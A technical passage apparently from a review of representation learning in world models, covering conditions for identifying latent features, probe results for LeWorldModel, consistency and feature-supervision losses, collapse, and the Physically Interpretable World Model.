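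The difference in speed may explain the worst row. Suppose the features in a noisy version of the two-feature world have correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 between steps. The square of the first feature then has a correlation of 0.81, well above the second feature's 0.5. If an encoder's two latents only have to be uncorrelated and have unit variance, the best encoder outputs the first feature and its square and drops the second feature. Requiring exactly Gaussian latents excludes that pair, but the theorem no longer determines the best encoder. In the Reacher data two frames apart, the square of 0.999 is 0.998, which is higher than joint 2's 0.996, and joint 2 was almost unreadable. This comparison doesn't fully predict which features are lost, since at eight frames the square is still slightly higher but the probe recovered both joints fairly well.

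Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data by exploration that resembles a random walk in every direction. This is easy in a simulator, but a real car can't explore states at random, and a monitor most needs data from the rare, dangerous ones.

### What the actions have to do

Zhang and colleagues extend the guarantee to world models with actions. They assume that the state changes linearly,

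s′ = As + Ba + ξ

where a is the action, ξ is Gaussian noise, and the states and actions in the data are jointly Gaussian. A and B are fixed matrices that describe how the state and the action affect the next state. The model predicts the next latents from the current latents and the action, again with the latents constrained to a standard normal distribution. Two conditions then guarantee recovery.

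The condition on the state generalises the point about speed. Take the direction in state space that is easiest to predict from the current state and action, and let p_max be the share of its variance that is predictable. Let p_min be the share for the hardest direction. The condition is

p_min > p_max²

so that even the least predictable true feature is more predictable than any nonlinear function of the others. Physical systems can easily violate it. If a slow object's position has a correlation of 0.99 between steps and its velocity 0.9, the shares are about 0.98 and 0.81, and 0.98² is 0.96. The condition is sufficient and not necessary, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiments the errors changed smoothly across the boundary instead of jumping.

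The other condition is that the actions vary even when the state doesn't. Suppose the true rule for a single feature is s′ = 0.9s + a and the policy that collected the data always chose a = −0.4s. Every recorded step then satisfies s′ = 0.5s. The rule s′ = 0.1s − a fits this data, and any more data from the same policy, equally well, even though it reverses the effect of the action. At s = 1, the action 0.4 takes the state to 1.3, but the false rule predicts −0.3.

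If both conditions hold, every optimal model has r(s) = Qs and a predictor that outputs Q(As + Ba), the true average next state in rotated coordinates. A probe can't establish this much, because the result also covers the response to actions that are rare in the data. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the policy becomes more predictable. If the random part of the actions has standard deviation σ, a model can have an average squared error of δ on actions like those recorded and δ/σ² on freely varied actions, which is a hundred times as large when σ = 0.1.

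The experiments followed the same trend. When σ was zero, models accurately predicted the outcomes of the policy's own actions but predicted those of other actions badly. More variation improved predictions for new actions and brought plans closer to their goals, but hardly changed the encoder's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested this only in simulated linear worlds, and they note that the theory requires each observation to determine the full state. A single camera frame usually does not contain enough information to do this.

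### What probes found in LeWorldModel

LeWM, the model without a decoder that solved CartPole from the true state but not from images, is trained in nearly the way these theorems describe. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (*LeWorldModel*, 2026) trained it from pixels on recorded episodes with two loss terms. One is the squared error between predicted and actual next latents. The other measures how far the latents are from a standard normal distribution by projecting them onto random directions and testing each projection for normality. Each image becomes 192 latents.

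The researchers probed the latents in several simulated tasks. In Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block on a plane, and in Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. The scores are correlations between the probe's estimate and the true value:

| Task | Feature | Linear probe | Neural-network probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | agent position | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| Push-T | block position | 0.986 | 0.999 |
| Push-T | block angle | 0.902 | 0.990 |
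| Cube | cube position | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Cube | position of the arm's hand | 0.991 | 0.998 |
| Cube | horizontal rotation of the hand | 0.124 | 0.213 |
| Cube | joint velocities | 0.095 | 0.386 |
| Cube | horizontal rotation of the cube | 0.062 | 0.164 |

A linear probe recovered positions almost perfectly, even though the model was given no positions during training. This suggests that prediction alone can be enough in practice even when the theorem's conditions don't hold, since the data came from scripted or expert behaviour rather than anything close to a Gaussian random walk.

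LeWM has serious trouble with rotations and velocities. A cube looks much the same after a quarter turn, which may explain part of the low score for its rotation. But the images did contain the hand's rotation, since a linear probe on DINO-WM, a world model built on a large pretrained image encoder, scored 0.828 on it. LeWM mostly failed to keep that information in a form the probes could use. When Maes and colleagues trained a decoder on the finished latents, the decoded forecasts showed the cube moving correctly but lost the angle of the hand.

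They also added a reconstruction loss during training, and success in Push-T fell from 96 to 86 per cent. They suggest that the loss made the latents carry visual detail irrelevant to control. The comparison covered three training runs and measured success, not readability, so it doesn't settle whether reconstruction would have preserved the missing rotations. It does suggest that combining the two objectives hurts performance in a real network, even though it would do no harm at the ideal optimum.

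Encoding positions accurately also didn't guarantee good plans. In TwoRoom, where an agent has to go through a door, a linear probe recovered the agent's position from LeWM's latents with a correlation of 0.996, but LeWM reached the goal less often than a rival model with equally readable latents. Maes and colleagues suspect that TwoRoom is too simple to fill a 192-dimensional normal distribution. The theorem assumes exactly as many latents as features, but designers rarely know how many features there are.

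### From a rotation to individual latents

Even when the features are recovered up to a rotation, each latent can still mix all of them, and no further condition on the latents' distribution can prevent this. Zheng and colleagues instead look at which parts of the observation each latent affects, and they call this set the latent's dependency footprint.

Suppose one feature affects sensors 1, 2 and 3, and another affects sensors 3 and 4, making five links between features and sensors. If a rotation mixes the two features, each new latent affects all four sensors, making eight links. The method, DSReg, therefore searches for the rotation with the fewest links. In the two-feature world, where x = s, it would choose the copying encoder, which has two links, over the sum-and-difference encoder, which has four.

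The guarantee needs two conditions besides a representation that is already correct up to a rotation:

- No two features have the same footprint. Footprints may overlap, and one may even contain another.
- The effects of different features on a sensor don't cancel. If a sensor responds to two features in exactly fixed proportions everywhere, some rotation can remove one of the links without separating the features.

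If both conditions hold, the rotation with the fewest links gives every feature its own latent, up to order and sign. Strictly linear sensors that each respond to several features can violate the condition on cancellation, but in simulations a nonlinear share of about 10 per cent restored good recovery.

DSReg freezes the trained encoder and picks a set of sample points. Around each point, it fits a linear regression that estimates how the observation changes with the latents. It then chooses the rotation that minimises the sum of the absolute values of the regression coefficients, which approximates counting links. Zheng and colleagues emphasise that this needs no labels or decoder, though the regressions do use the observations. An autoencoder already has a decoder, whose derivatives could in principle supply the same information.

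They trained encoders on rendered images with eight features and used MCC to score the one-to-one match between latents and features. The rotation raised MCC from 0.63 to 0.96 in scenes where each feature set the brightness of one coloured region, from 0.59 to 0.96 in scenes where each feature moved one object along its own lane, and from 0.64 to 0.92 on 3DShapes, an existing image dataset. The linear probe's R² stayed the same in every case, as it must under a rotation.

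The separate lanes matter because a ball that can roll anywhere in the image has a horizontal and a vertical position, and both affect every pixel the ball can reach. Their footprints are identical, so DSReg cannot distinguish them from any rotated pair of axes. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this limit but suggest that the real world might not produce identical footprints. This seems too optimistic for camera images, where freely moving objects are common. DSReg could still separate the ball from other objects, leaving its two coordinates together as a block.

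Its score was much lower, about 0.60, on dSprites, a set of images of single shapes that move in both directions. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the encoder, because a linear probe reached only 0.53 before any rotation. Shared footprints could also be part of the reason. All their tests used simulated or rendered data.

### Putting names on recovered variables

Even if training recovers one latent for each feature, up to order and sign, a monitor still can't use them. The latents are standardised numbers without units, and nothing in the model indicates which one is a car's position and which is its speed. Someone has to use observations with known values to match each latent to a named feature and convert it into metres or degrees.

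Matching a latent to a known variable may take very few labels. Suppose a latent z is −1 when a car is at 3 metres and +1 when it is at 7 metres. The conversion to metres is then s = 5 + 2z. But two labels can't show that z is the right latent, because a straight line perfectly fits any latent that has different values at those two points. Without noise, a third label will normally rule out the wrong latents. Noise increases the number of labels needed, and so does having more latents, since some will match a handful of labels by chance.

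Zheng and colleagues tested this with a readout that uses a few labelled examples to choose one latent and fit a line to it. In a synthetic world with eight features and eight labels, the readout did worse than guessing the average when it used the unrotated latents, but came close to the linear probe's 0.988 after DSReg. On the rendered scenes, the same kind of readout's R² rose from −0.08 to 0.88 for the coloured regions and from −0.14 to 0.90 for the moving objects.

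The comparison is a little unfair to the unrotated latents, because the readout is allowed to use only one of them. A designer who knows the features only up to a rotation would fit a weighted sum of all the latents. Without noise, that takes one label for each weight and one for the constant, so nine for eight latents and 193 for LeWM's 192. Using individual latents therefore saves a negligible number of labels with eight latents and a large number with 192, but the saving matters only if labels are hard to get, and a simulator can generate them with almost no effort.

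The argument for doing without feature supervision therefore best supports using only a few labels, added after training. A few labels can identify what a latent represents, but a monitor needs many more to check that the latent stays accurate in rare states. Labels added after training also can't restore information the encoder has left out, which in LeWM's case may include the rotation of the robot's hand.

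## Losses that make latents consistent with one another

LeWM learns by predicting its own encoder's next output. Researchers call the prediction error a consistency loss, a name they also use for several other losses. Most of these losses compare latents only with other latents, so they don't tie a latent to a position or a speed. A safety monitor needs that link, which the name wrongly suggests these losses provide.

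### Three comparisons

*Latent self-consistency* compares the predicted next latents with the encoding of the observation that actually followed:

L_self = ‖F(E(xₜ), aₜ) − E(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Consistency losses matter most in long forecasts. *Looped World Models* (2026) uses a multi-step version in a model that decodes only the last step of a forecast. Without this loss, the intermediate latents would have no training signal and could drift into meaningless regions. *Structured Latent Dynamics for Long-Horizon Embodied World Models* (2026) applies the loss at every step of the forecast, alongside an observation-space prediction loss.

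*Cycle consistency* decodes a latent vector, encodes the result and compares it with the original:

L_cycle = ‖E(D(z)) − z‖²

If reconstruction is perfect, D(E(x)) = x, so L_cycle is already zero for every latent vector that comes from a real observation. It can be nonzero only when reconstruction is imperfect or when z comes from elsewhere, such as the predictor or an engineer's edit. For example, the three-latent model encodes a state as (s₁, s₂, s₁) and decodes by returning the first two latents. If someone edits (3, 1, 3) to (3, 1, 2), the decoder still returns (3, 1), which the encoder turns back into (3, 1, 3). L_cycle is then 1, which correctly flags (3, 1, 2) as a latent vector that no observation could have produced.

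Researchers have used this loss for different purposes. *Unsupervised Detection of Lesions in Brain MRI using constrained adversarial auto-encoders* (2018) adds it to the reconstruction loss so that similar scans get similar latents. *H3AE* (2025) uses a version of it to improve video reconstruction, and *Cycle-Consistent World Models for Domain Independent Latent Imagination* (2021) gives two visual domains one latent space so that the same policy can work in both. Ordinary training doesn't necessarily make the loss small. In *Self-Reconstruction Dynamics for Autoencoder Reconstruction Refinement* (2026), correcting the latents improved reconstruction on six image datasets, but decoding and re-encoding the corrected latents made it worse than before the correction.

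*Cross-run agreement* compares two encoders, E₁ and E₂, from separate training runs. It is the R² after the best affine alignment, meaning a matrix W and a constant vector b:

agreement = max over W and b of R²(E₂(x), W·E₁(x) + b)

This is usually a test and not a training loss, since encoders trained to agree would no longer be independent.

### Perfect consistency with mixed latents

The sum-and-difference model gets a perfect result on all three, even though neither of its latents is s₁ or s₂. It encodes the observation (3, 1) as (4, 2) and predicts the next latents (3.2, 2.2). The next observation is (2.7, 0.5), which the encoder turns into (2.7 + 0.5, 2.7 − 0.5) = (3.2, 2.2), so L_self is zero. Decoding the prediction and re-encoding it also returns (3.2, 2.2), so L_cycle is zero. A matrix converts the copying model's latents exactly into the sum-and-difference model's latents, so the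 agreement between the two models is 1.

The same holds for any invertible map M. If F(z) equals the next encoding, applying M to both sides keeps them equal. Self-consistency therefore doesn't distinguish between the models from the reparameterisation argument.

*What Makes a Latent Space Shared?* (2026), a paper on autoencoders for motion data, gives an example in which cycle consistency fails to align the latents. Two encoders receive identical data but output the features in different orders and with different signs, and every reconstruction and cycle loss has the same value for both. Suppose one encoder outputs (s₁, s₂) and the other (−s₂, s₁). Each works perfectly with its own decoder, but if the second decoder receives the first encoder's latents (3, 1), it returns (1, −3) instead of (3, 1).

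Latents that mix features can also be harder to use. Zheng and colleagues compared rotated latents with latents that DSReg had separated, in six tests of components that should each depend on only a few features. The tests included editing images, planning from a few examples and detecting surprising transitions. The separated latents did better in all six, although readouts that could combine all the latents worked equally well on both.

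### What self-consistency does for planning

The best argument for self-consistency concerns planning. A planner that tries out actions inside the latent model needs predicted latents that match what the encoder will later output. Shu, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive Coding for Locally-Linear Control*, proved a bound on the cost of a mismatch. Their encoder and predictor output probability distributions, so they measure the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. Let R be the average divergence between the encoding of the next observation and the predicted next latents. If a planner chooses the T actions that look best in the latent model, then in the real system

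cost of its plan − lowest possible cost ≤ 2T² · c_max · U · √(2R)

Here c_max is the largest possible cost of one step and U is the size of the range of actions. When R is zero, the plan is optimal. Otherwise the bound is very loose. With ten steps, c_max = 1, U = 1 and R = 0.005, it allows an excess cost of 20, although the total cost can't exceed 10.

Their experiments give more practical evidence by testing control of a pendulum from images. The main loss was contrastive and trained the predictor to give the true next latents a higher probability than incorrect alternatives. Adding a self-consistency loss raised the share of time spent in the goal region from 31 to 99 per cent for balancing the pendulum, and from 7 to 58 per cent for swinging it up.

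The contrastive loss alone was not enough because it can favour predictions that are far from the true latents. Suppose a system stays at either 1 or −1. A predictor that outputs 100 for the first state and −100 for the second still makes the right answer far more probable than the wrong one, but its forecasts are useless for planning. When Shu and colleagues froze a trained encoder and retrained only the predictor, balancing succeeded 91 per cent of the time with self-consistency added and 47 per cent with the contrastive loss alone.

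However, the bound computes cost from the encoder's latents, typically as the distance between the current latents and those of a goal image. If the encoder gave every image the same latents, that distance would always be zero, so every plan would count as perfect.

### Collapse to a constant

If the encoder and predictor always output (0, 0), L_self is exactly zero, a failure researchers call collapse. Collapse can also be gradual. If an encoder multiplies its latents by 0.01 and the predictor adjusts, L_self falls by a factor of 10,000 without any improvement in the forecasts. Shu and colleagues prevented this by adding noise of a fixed size to the next latents, so that keeping the latents far apart lowered the contrastive loss. Without the noise, the average squared length of the latents fell from 16.2 to 0.04, and the pendulum never swung up even though the self-consistency score improved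 greatly.

Reconstruction rules out a constant encoder because the decoder needs latents that differ between observations. If the only observations are (3, 1) and (2.7, 0.5), constant latents force the decoder to output the same answer for both. The best output is their average, (2.85, 0.75), which leaves an L_rec of 0.085. Reconstruction doesn't prevent the latents from shrinking, though, because the decoder can multiply by 100 what the encoder has multiplied by 0.01. A small L_self is therefore meaningless unless it is compared with the spread of the latents, as it is in the R² used for latent rollout consistency (LRC).

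The normal-distribution constraint in LeWM and LeJEPA excludes both constant and shrunken latents.

A stop-gradient works differently. It treats one side of the comparison as a fixed number when the optimiser updates the weights. Suppose a single feature follows s′ = 0.9s plus noise, the encoder outputs z = ws, and the predictor outputs fz. The average of L_self is

w²[(f − 0.9)² · (average of s²) + (noise variance)]

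Even the best predictor, f = 0.9, leaves the noise term, so ordinary training keeps shrinking w. With a stop-gradient on the target ws′, w can affect the loss only through the prediction. The gradient with respect to w is then

2wf(f − 0.9) · (average of s²)

This is zero once f reaches 0.9, so w stops changing. The constant encoder, w = 0, still has zero loss, but training no longer moves w towards 0 if the predictor adapts quickly enough.

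DreamerV3 combines reconstruction with stop-gradients. Its two divergence terms compare q, the encoder's distribution over latents, with p, the distribution predicted from the recurrent memory without the current image:

L_dyn = max(1, KL(sg(q) ‖ p))

L_rep = max(1, KL(q ‖ sg(p)))

The symbol sg marks the side that stays fixed. L_dyn, with weight 1, trains the predictor to match the encoder. L_rep, with weight 0.1, makes the encoder's output easier to predict. The match matters because Dreamer's policy learns entirely from predicted latents. But making the encoder more predictable can also remove information from the latents, because latents with no information about the input are the easiest to predict. Hafner and colleagues therefore keep the second weight small and switch each term off once its divergence is below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so that training can focus on reconstruction and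 the other predictions.

Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, tested whether the divergence terms were enough without reconstruction in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft. The score fell to 3.2 per cent, from DreamerV3's published 14.5 per cent. They then trained the model to predict a continuous embedding of the next image, with a stop-gradient on the target and a higher learning rate for the predictor. This variant scored 16.2 per cent, about the same as DreamerV3, but only 6.3 per cent when they removed the divergence terms. A self-consistency loss can thus replace reconstruction in at least one game, although the model still learned to predict rewards.

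### Merging different outcomes

An encoder that avoids complete collapse can still give different outcomes the same latents. In *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider two actions that lead from the same state to visibly different outcomes, such as pushing a block left or right. If the encoder gives both outcomes the same latents, the predictor can output those latents for either action. L_self is then zero for both transitions, even though the model no longer represents which way the block went.

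Their remedy is to add a network I that predicts the action from successive latents:

L_action = ‖I(zₜ, zₜ₊₁) − aₜ‖²

After a merger, I receives the same input in both cases and has to give the same answer. Its best answer is the average action. If a₁ occurs with probability p and a₂ with probability 1 − p, the average loss is at least

p(1 − p) · ‖a₁ − a₂‖²

If the encoder merges the outcomes of equally common pushes of −1 and +1, I outputs 0 and the loss is 0.25 × 4 = 1. An encoder that keeps the outcomes apart can reduce the loss to zero. A pixel decoder would also penalise the merger, but only weakly if few pixels differ.

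Shi and colleagues added this loss to LeWM. They trained on the same physical recordings with one appearance or with many, varying features such as colours and backgrounds. Each episode kept one appearance throughout. The table shows the percentage of successful plans:

| Task | Appearances | LeWM | With action prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 1 | 72.2 | 87.5 |
| Push-T | 24 | 9.1 | 77.2 |
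| TwoRoom | 1 | 88.5 | 91.1 |
| TwoRoom | 36 | 53.2 | 97.3 |
| Cube | 1 | 60.9 | 71.1 |
| Cube | 24 | 60.7 | 75.4 |

On the fourth task, Reacher, both versions always succeeded. In a control experiment on Push-T with 24 appearances, success fell from 75.5 to 21.1 per cent when the action loss could not update the encoder, and to 9.4 per cent when the researchers shuffled the action labels. The benefit therefore depended on using correct action labels to update the encoder.

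One likely explanation is that a fixed appearance is perfectly predictable, so latents that encode colours and backgrounds can be well spread out and self-consistent without tracking the block. Shi and colleagues did not directly measure whether the trained encoders merged outcomes, however, so the link between the proposition and the large gains remains a hypothesis. Even with action prediction, success was only 13.4 per cent on appearances absent from training.

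Predicting actions doesn't produce named coordinates either, because the action predictor I can undo any M before estimating the action. It also does nothing to preserve a feature that neither responds to the actions nor changes their effects, such as the colour of a traffic light that the car must obey.

### A correct decoder with the wrong latents

Work on sparse autoencoders shows that a correct decoder doesn't guarantee correct latents. Researchers use these autoencoders to look for concepts inside large models. Each autoencoder has many latents, only a few of which are active for any input. The decoder multiplies each latent by its own fixed direction and adds up the results. The set of directions is called the dictionary.

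Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the true latents are (0, 0, 1), which produce the input (1, 1). An encoder that outputs (1, 1, 0) reconstructs this input exactly with the correct dictionary, but it activates two wrong latents and misses the right one.

*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders*, which Marco Fumero presented at a workshop in April 2026, derives upper and lower bounds on this error. The upper bound depends on how similar the dictionary's directions are and how many latents are active. The lower bound shows that unstable interaction between the encoder and decoder is another source of error. The paper adds a latent self-consistency regulariser to counter this instability and reports better recovery on synthetic and real data. An earlier paper, *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics* (2025), studied how latents move under repeated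 decoding and encoding.

A sparse autoencoder has no predictor F, so this regulariser is closer in purpose to L_cycle than to L_self. It can remove errors that come from instability, but not stable ones like the error in the example above, where the decoder turns (1, 1, 0) into (1, 1) and the encoder turns that back into (1, 1, 0).

Part of the problem may be that the encoder is too simple. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that the nearly linear encoders in common use can't compute the usual sparse solutions, even when the dictionary is known. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replaced the encoder with a separate optimisation for each input, which recovered the true latents almost perfectly in 16 synthetic settings. On vision and language models, whose true latents are unknown, they measured agreement between training runs instead. Agreement was 35.9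 per cent higher for the latents, and 17.6 per cent higher for the dictionary, than the average of six sparse autoencoders.

### Agreement across training runs

Using agreement in this way assumes that models that agree are probably right. *Position* (2025), which urges researchers to measure the consistency of sparse autoencoders, found that, on synthetic data, agreement was a reliable proxy for recovering the true features. Results from world models are less encouraging.

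*world2vec* trains small world models by applying L_self over many steps. Its predictor estimates how fast the latents change instead of their next values. One version prevents collapse with a contrastive loss, and the other with the same normal-distribution penalty as LeWM. The researchers measured cross-run agreement with the affine alignment defined above, and LRC one second ahead, both as percentages averaged over Pendulum, Reacher and CartPole:

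| Model | Agreement | LRC |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 43.4 | 52.3 |
| TD-MPC2 | 87.5 | 15.5 |
| LeWM | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| world2vec, contrastive | 95.5 | 97.7 |
| world2vec, normal penalty | 96.9 | 96.1 |

LeWM's encoders agreed almost perfectly even though its forecasts failed completely, because agreement compares only the encoders and a bad predictor doesn't lower it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, however, had found that LeWM forecast accurately ten steps ahead on CartPole, so its LRC seems to depend heavily on the horizon and the training setup.

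Good forecasts and high agreement don't guarantee that the latents contain the state. On CartPole, the version of world2vec with the normal penalty had an agreement of 97.2 per cent and an LRC of 88.9 per cent, but a neural-network probe recovered the true state with an R² of only 0.39. The contrastive version had slightly lower agreement, at 93.2 per cent, but the probe's R² was 0.80, so choosing between the two by agreement would favour the version from which the probe recovered the state much less accurately.

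Low agreement is more informative. DreamerV3's 43.4 per cent agreement means no affine map accurately converts one run's latents into another's, so an engineer can't rely on one to transfer a linear readout of position to a retrained model.

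## Losses that tie latents to named input features

An engineer who needs a latent for position can measure positions during training and penalise the encoder whenever its latent differs from the measurement. This penalty is a feature-consistency loss. In the simplest version, training adds it to the observation-space prediction loss:

L = L_pred + λ · Σᵢ (zᵢ − sᵢ)²

The sum runs over the named features, each of which has its own latent. The weight λ determines how heavily the loss penalizes a gap between a latent and its feature, relative to an error in the forecast.

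In the two-feature world, the sum-and-difference encoder turns the state (3, 1) into (4, 2), so its squared gap is (4 − 3)² + (2 − 1)² = 2. The copying encoder's gap is 0. Both models forecast perfectly, so their total losses are 2λ and 0, and the copying model has the lower loss for any positive λ. The reparameterisation argument no longer applies, because the loss now depends directly on the latents.

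A single labelled state would not be enough to tie each latent to its feature. The encoder z = (3s₂, s₁ − 2s₂) mixes the two features but still maps (3, 1) to (3, 1), as copying would. At a second state, (2.7, 0.5), it outputs (1.5, 1.7), so the squared error is 1.44 + 1.44 = 2.88. If the encoder is linear and has no constant term, only copying matches the labels at both states. A neural network can match both labels and still deviate from copying at other states, so it needs labels throughout the region where the latent will be used.

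The same penalty can apply to the forecast, by comparing the predicted latent with the feature's value at the next step. A safety monitor uses the predicted position, so this version penalises the error that affects the monitor.

### A fixed coordinate or a trained probe

A less demanding option trains a probe together with the world model:

L_probe = (w·z + b − sᵢ)²

Training adjusts the probe's weights w and constant b along with the encoder, so the probe can change what the encoder preserves, whereas an ordinary probe only measures a finished model. This makes the feature linearly decodable, or decodable but not necessarily linearly if the probe is a neural network. It doesn't separate the features, since the sum-and-difference encoder reaches zero loss with w = (½, ½) and b = 0.

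This helps most when the encoder would otherwise drop the feature, as with the four-pixel ball that barely affects the pixel loss. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere across an image 64 pixels wide and the latents contain no information about its position, the probe's best prediction is the middle, which gives a mean squared error of about 341.

A fixed coordinate is more useful for editing a feature, because the editor knows which number to change and in which units. But raw units weight the features unevenly. An error of 1 per cent of the range adds 10,000 times as much to a squared-error loss for a feature with a range of 100 as for one with a range of 1. Dividing each error by the feature's range removes the imbalance.

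### Naming only some of the features

If every latent is tied to a named feature, no latents remain to encode the rest of a camera image, such as shadows, clouds and the colour of the road. A decoder that receives only positions and speeds can't reconstruct these details, so designers add residual latents, which have no feature labels. Peper and colleagues describe a driving model with three branches: one for the car and its environment, one for how other road users move relative to one another, and one for whatever else in the scene is relevant.

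When only some features are labelled, editing a labelled latent can also change the unlabelled features. Suppose an engineer labels only s₁, and the encoder outputs (s₁, s₁ + s₂), which is (3, 4) when s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 1. The first latent is exactly right, and the model can still forecast perfectly. But if the engineer changes the first latent from 3 to 2 and leaves the second at 4, the decoder returns (2, 2) instead of (2, 1). A monitor could still use the first latent to read s₁, but an engineer who edits it to find out what would happen from a different position would get a wrong answer.

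### Weaker kinds of label

Outside a simulator, exact values for every step are often unavailable. Peper and colleagues advocate using every signal a designer has, each with a suitable loss. If only some steps have labels, a model can learn from those and then provisionally label the rest, although its early mistakes then become training targets.

A sensor may give only a range, from l to u. One suitable loss penalises a latent only when it leaves the range:

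L_range = max(0, l − zᵢ)² + max(0, zᵢ − u)²

If a sensor places the temperature between 60 and 70 degrees, a latent of 62 costs nothing and a latent of 73 costs 9. This loss doesn't choose between values inside the range. Peper and colleagues suggest making use of coarse position labels through a smoothness loss, where p is the position:

L_smooth = Σ (pₜ − 2pₜ₊₁ + pₜ₊₂)²

The positions 1, 2, 3 give a loss of zero because the velocity is constant. A ball that bounces off a wall and goes 2, 3, 2 gives a loss of (2 − 6 + 2)² = 4, even if all three positions are correct. The loss therefore suits objects that move steadily, such as a cruising car, better than objects that change direction abruptly, such as a billiard ball.

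Some losses need no labels. For example, brightness does not affect position, so an engineer can brighten an image and penalise any change in the physical latents. A latent that never changes would also minimise this penalty, so such losses can only supplement labels.

### The Physically Interpretable World Model

*Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning* combines several of these options in one system, the Physically Interpretable World Model (PIWM). Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin designed it for cases where a sensor such as GPS supplies a rough distribution for each feature instead of an exact value. For every step, they draw 50 samples ξ from that distribution, and the loss pulls the physical latents z_p towards the average:

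L_feat = ‖z_p − μ̂‖², where μ̂ = (ξ₁ + … + ξ₅₀)/50

They compare one-stage and two-stage encoders, each with continuous or discrete latents.

The one-stage continuous encoder outputs 64 latents. A fixed subset, z_p, is for the named features, and the others, z_v, are residual latents for visual detail. One objective trains the encoder and decoder together:

L_rec + λ‖z_p − μ̂‖² + β · KL(z_v ‖ standard normal)

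The last term pulls only the residual latents towards a standard normal distribution, since on z_p it would work against calibration.

The one-stage discrete encoder chooses from a codebook of 512 vectors. Each vector has a visual part, which training adjusts, and a physical part, which is a fixed combination of feature values. The physical latents are the average of the physical parts that the encoder selects, so selecting positions of 2.5 and 3.5 gives 3. Averaging makes up for some of the codebook's coarseness. With 512 vectors, a complete grid over CartPole's four state variables would allow fewer than five values for each, since 5⁴ is 625.

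The two-stage encoder starts with an ordinary autoencoder, again either continuous or with a codebook, which learns from images without any feature labels. After freezing its encoder, the researchers train a second encoder E_p, which turns the frozen latents z into the named features, and a decoder D_p, which turns these back into z:

λ₁‖E_p(z) − μ̂‖² + λ₂‖z − D_p(E_p(z))‖²

E_p is in effect a neural-network probe whose output replaces the original latents, so it can't recover anything the first stage dropped. Its output also contains only the named features, so D_p can't reconstruct details they don't determine, such as a cloud.

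The forecasts come from equations of motion with between 4 and 10 unknown parameters θ, such as masses and lengths. The equations receive the action and the physical latents from two successive steps, which lets them work out velocities:

ẑₜ₊₂ = F(zₜ, zₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁; θ)

Training fits θ by comparing the forecast several steps ahead with the average label for that step. The encoders are frozen by then, so a forecast error can change θ but not the latents. PIWM therefore isn't trained end to end, even in its one-stage version, where "one-stage" refers only to the encoder.

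The equations take only the physical latents as input, so changing the position latent must change the predicted position as the equations specify. A probe does not ensure that the forecast depends on a latent in this way. In the three-latent model, the forecast did not depend on one of the latents, even though that latent was perfectly calibrated.

### Sampled labels and noisy labels

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin argue that their supervision is strictly weaker than training on noisy labels because the model never receives even a corrupted version of the true state, only samples from an unknown distribution. But the way they generated the labels contradicts this.

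For a feature with true value s and range X, they first shifted the true value by a random amount:

centre = s + Δ, with Δ uniform between −½δX and ½δX

They then drew the 50 samples uniformly from an interval of width δX around that centre. The label width δ was 0, 5 or 10 per cent. The loss uses only the average of the samples, which is

μ̂ = s + Δ + e

where e is the error from drawing a finite number of samples. Both Δ and e average to zero, so μ̂ is the true value plus zero-mean noise, which is a noisy label in the ordinary sense. Its standard deviation is about 0.29δX. For a position with a range of 10 metres and a δ of 10 per cent, that is 29 centimetres. Almost all of it comes from Δ, because averaging 50 samples makes e about seven times smaller.

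Training with squared error copes well with such noise. If the noise is independent of the image, the expected loss splits into two parts:

average of (z − μ̂)² = average of (z − s)² + noise variance

The encoder can't affect the noise variance, so with unlimited data the best encoder is the same as with exact labels. The 50 samples also contain information that a single noisy label lacks, but the loss doesn't use it. Their spread shows how wide the interval is, and the true value always lies inside that interval.

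The paper's formal assumption is weaker than what the experiments test. It requires only that the true value lie within a certain distance of the distribution's mean, so it allows a sensor that always reads too high. If Δ were always ½δX, the encoder in the example would learn positions half a metre too large, and more data would not correct them. Real sensors often have constant errors of this kind, so testing one would have been more demanding.

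### Results on three control tasks

The researchers tested PIWM on CartPole, Lunar Lander (a spacecraft that fires its engines to land), and Donkey Car (a small self-driving car on a track). The paper calls Donkey Car a real robotic platform, but according to its appendix, the car's physics come from the Unity simulator. For each task, the researchers recorded 60,000 trajectories of at least 50 steps, using both random actions and trained controllers, and then forecast 30 steps ahead.

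The researchers present the forecast errors as curves, not exact values. On Donkey Car, both two-stage versions had lower errors than the earlier methods they were compared with, and the discrete two-stage version was the most accurate and stable. The one-stage continuous version was competitive with it and sometimes better, while the one-stage discrete version was less stable. The researchers suggest that a codebook filters out visual noise when it only has to represent images, but is hard to train when the same encoder must also match the feature labels.

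Two comparison methods, DVBF and SINDYc, made their forecasts from the labelled latents of PIWM's continuous autoencoder, but their errors grew much faster than PIWM's. Interpretable latents alone therefore don't explain PIWM's accuracy, which evidently also depended on knowing the form of the equations of motion.

The appendix gives exact numbers for a different test. The researchers passed reconstructed images to each task's controller and measured how well it still chose its actions. Each cell gives the results for label widths of 0, 5 and 10 per cent:

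| Encoder | Donkey Car, action error | Lunar Lander, correct actions (%) | CartPole, correct actions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-stage, continuous | 0.12 / 0.13 / 0.15 | 93.0 / 90.5 / 87.1 | 98.0 / 96.5 / 94.0 |
| One-stage, discrete | 0.21 / 0.29 / 0.32 | 85.5 / 82.1 / 78.3 | 95.0 / 91.5 / 87.2 |
| Two-stage, continuous | 0.15 / 0.16 / 0.22 | 86.2 / 83.5 / 80.0 | 95.5 / 92.0 / 88.0 |
| Two-stage, discrete | 0.15 / 0.17 / 0.19 | 91.5 / 88.6 / 84.5 | 97.2 / 95.0 / 92.5 |

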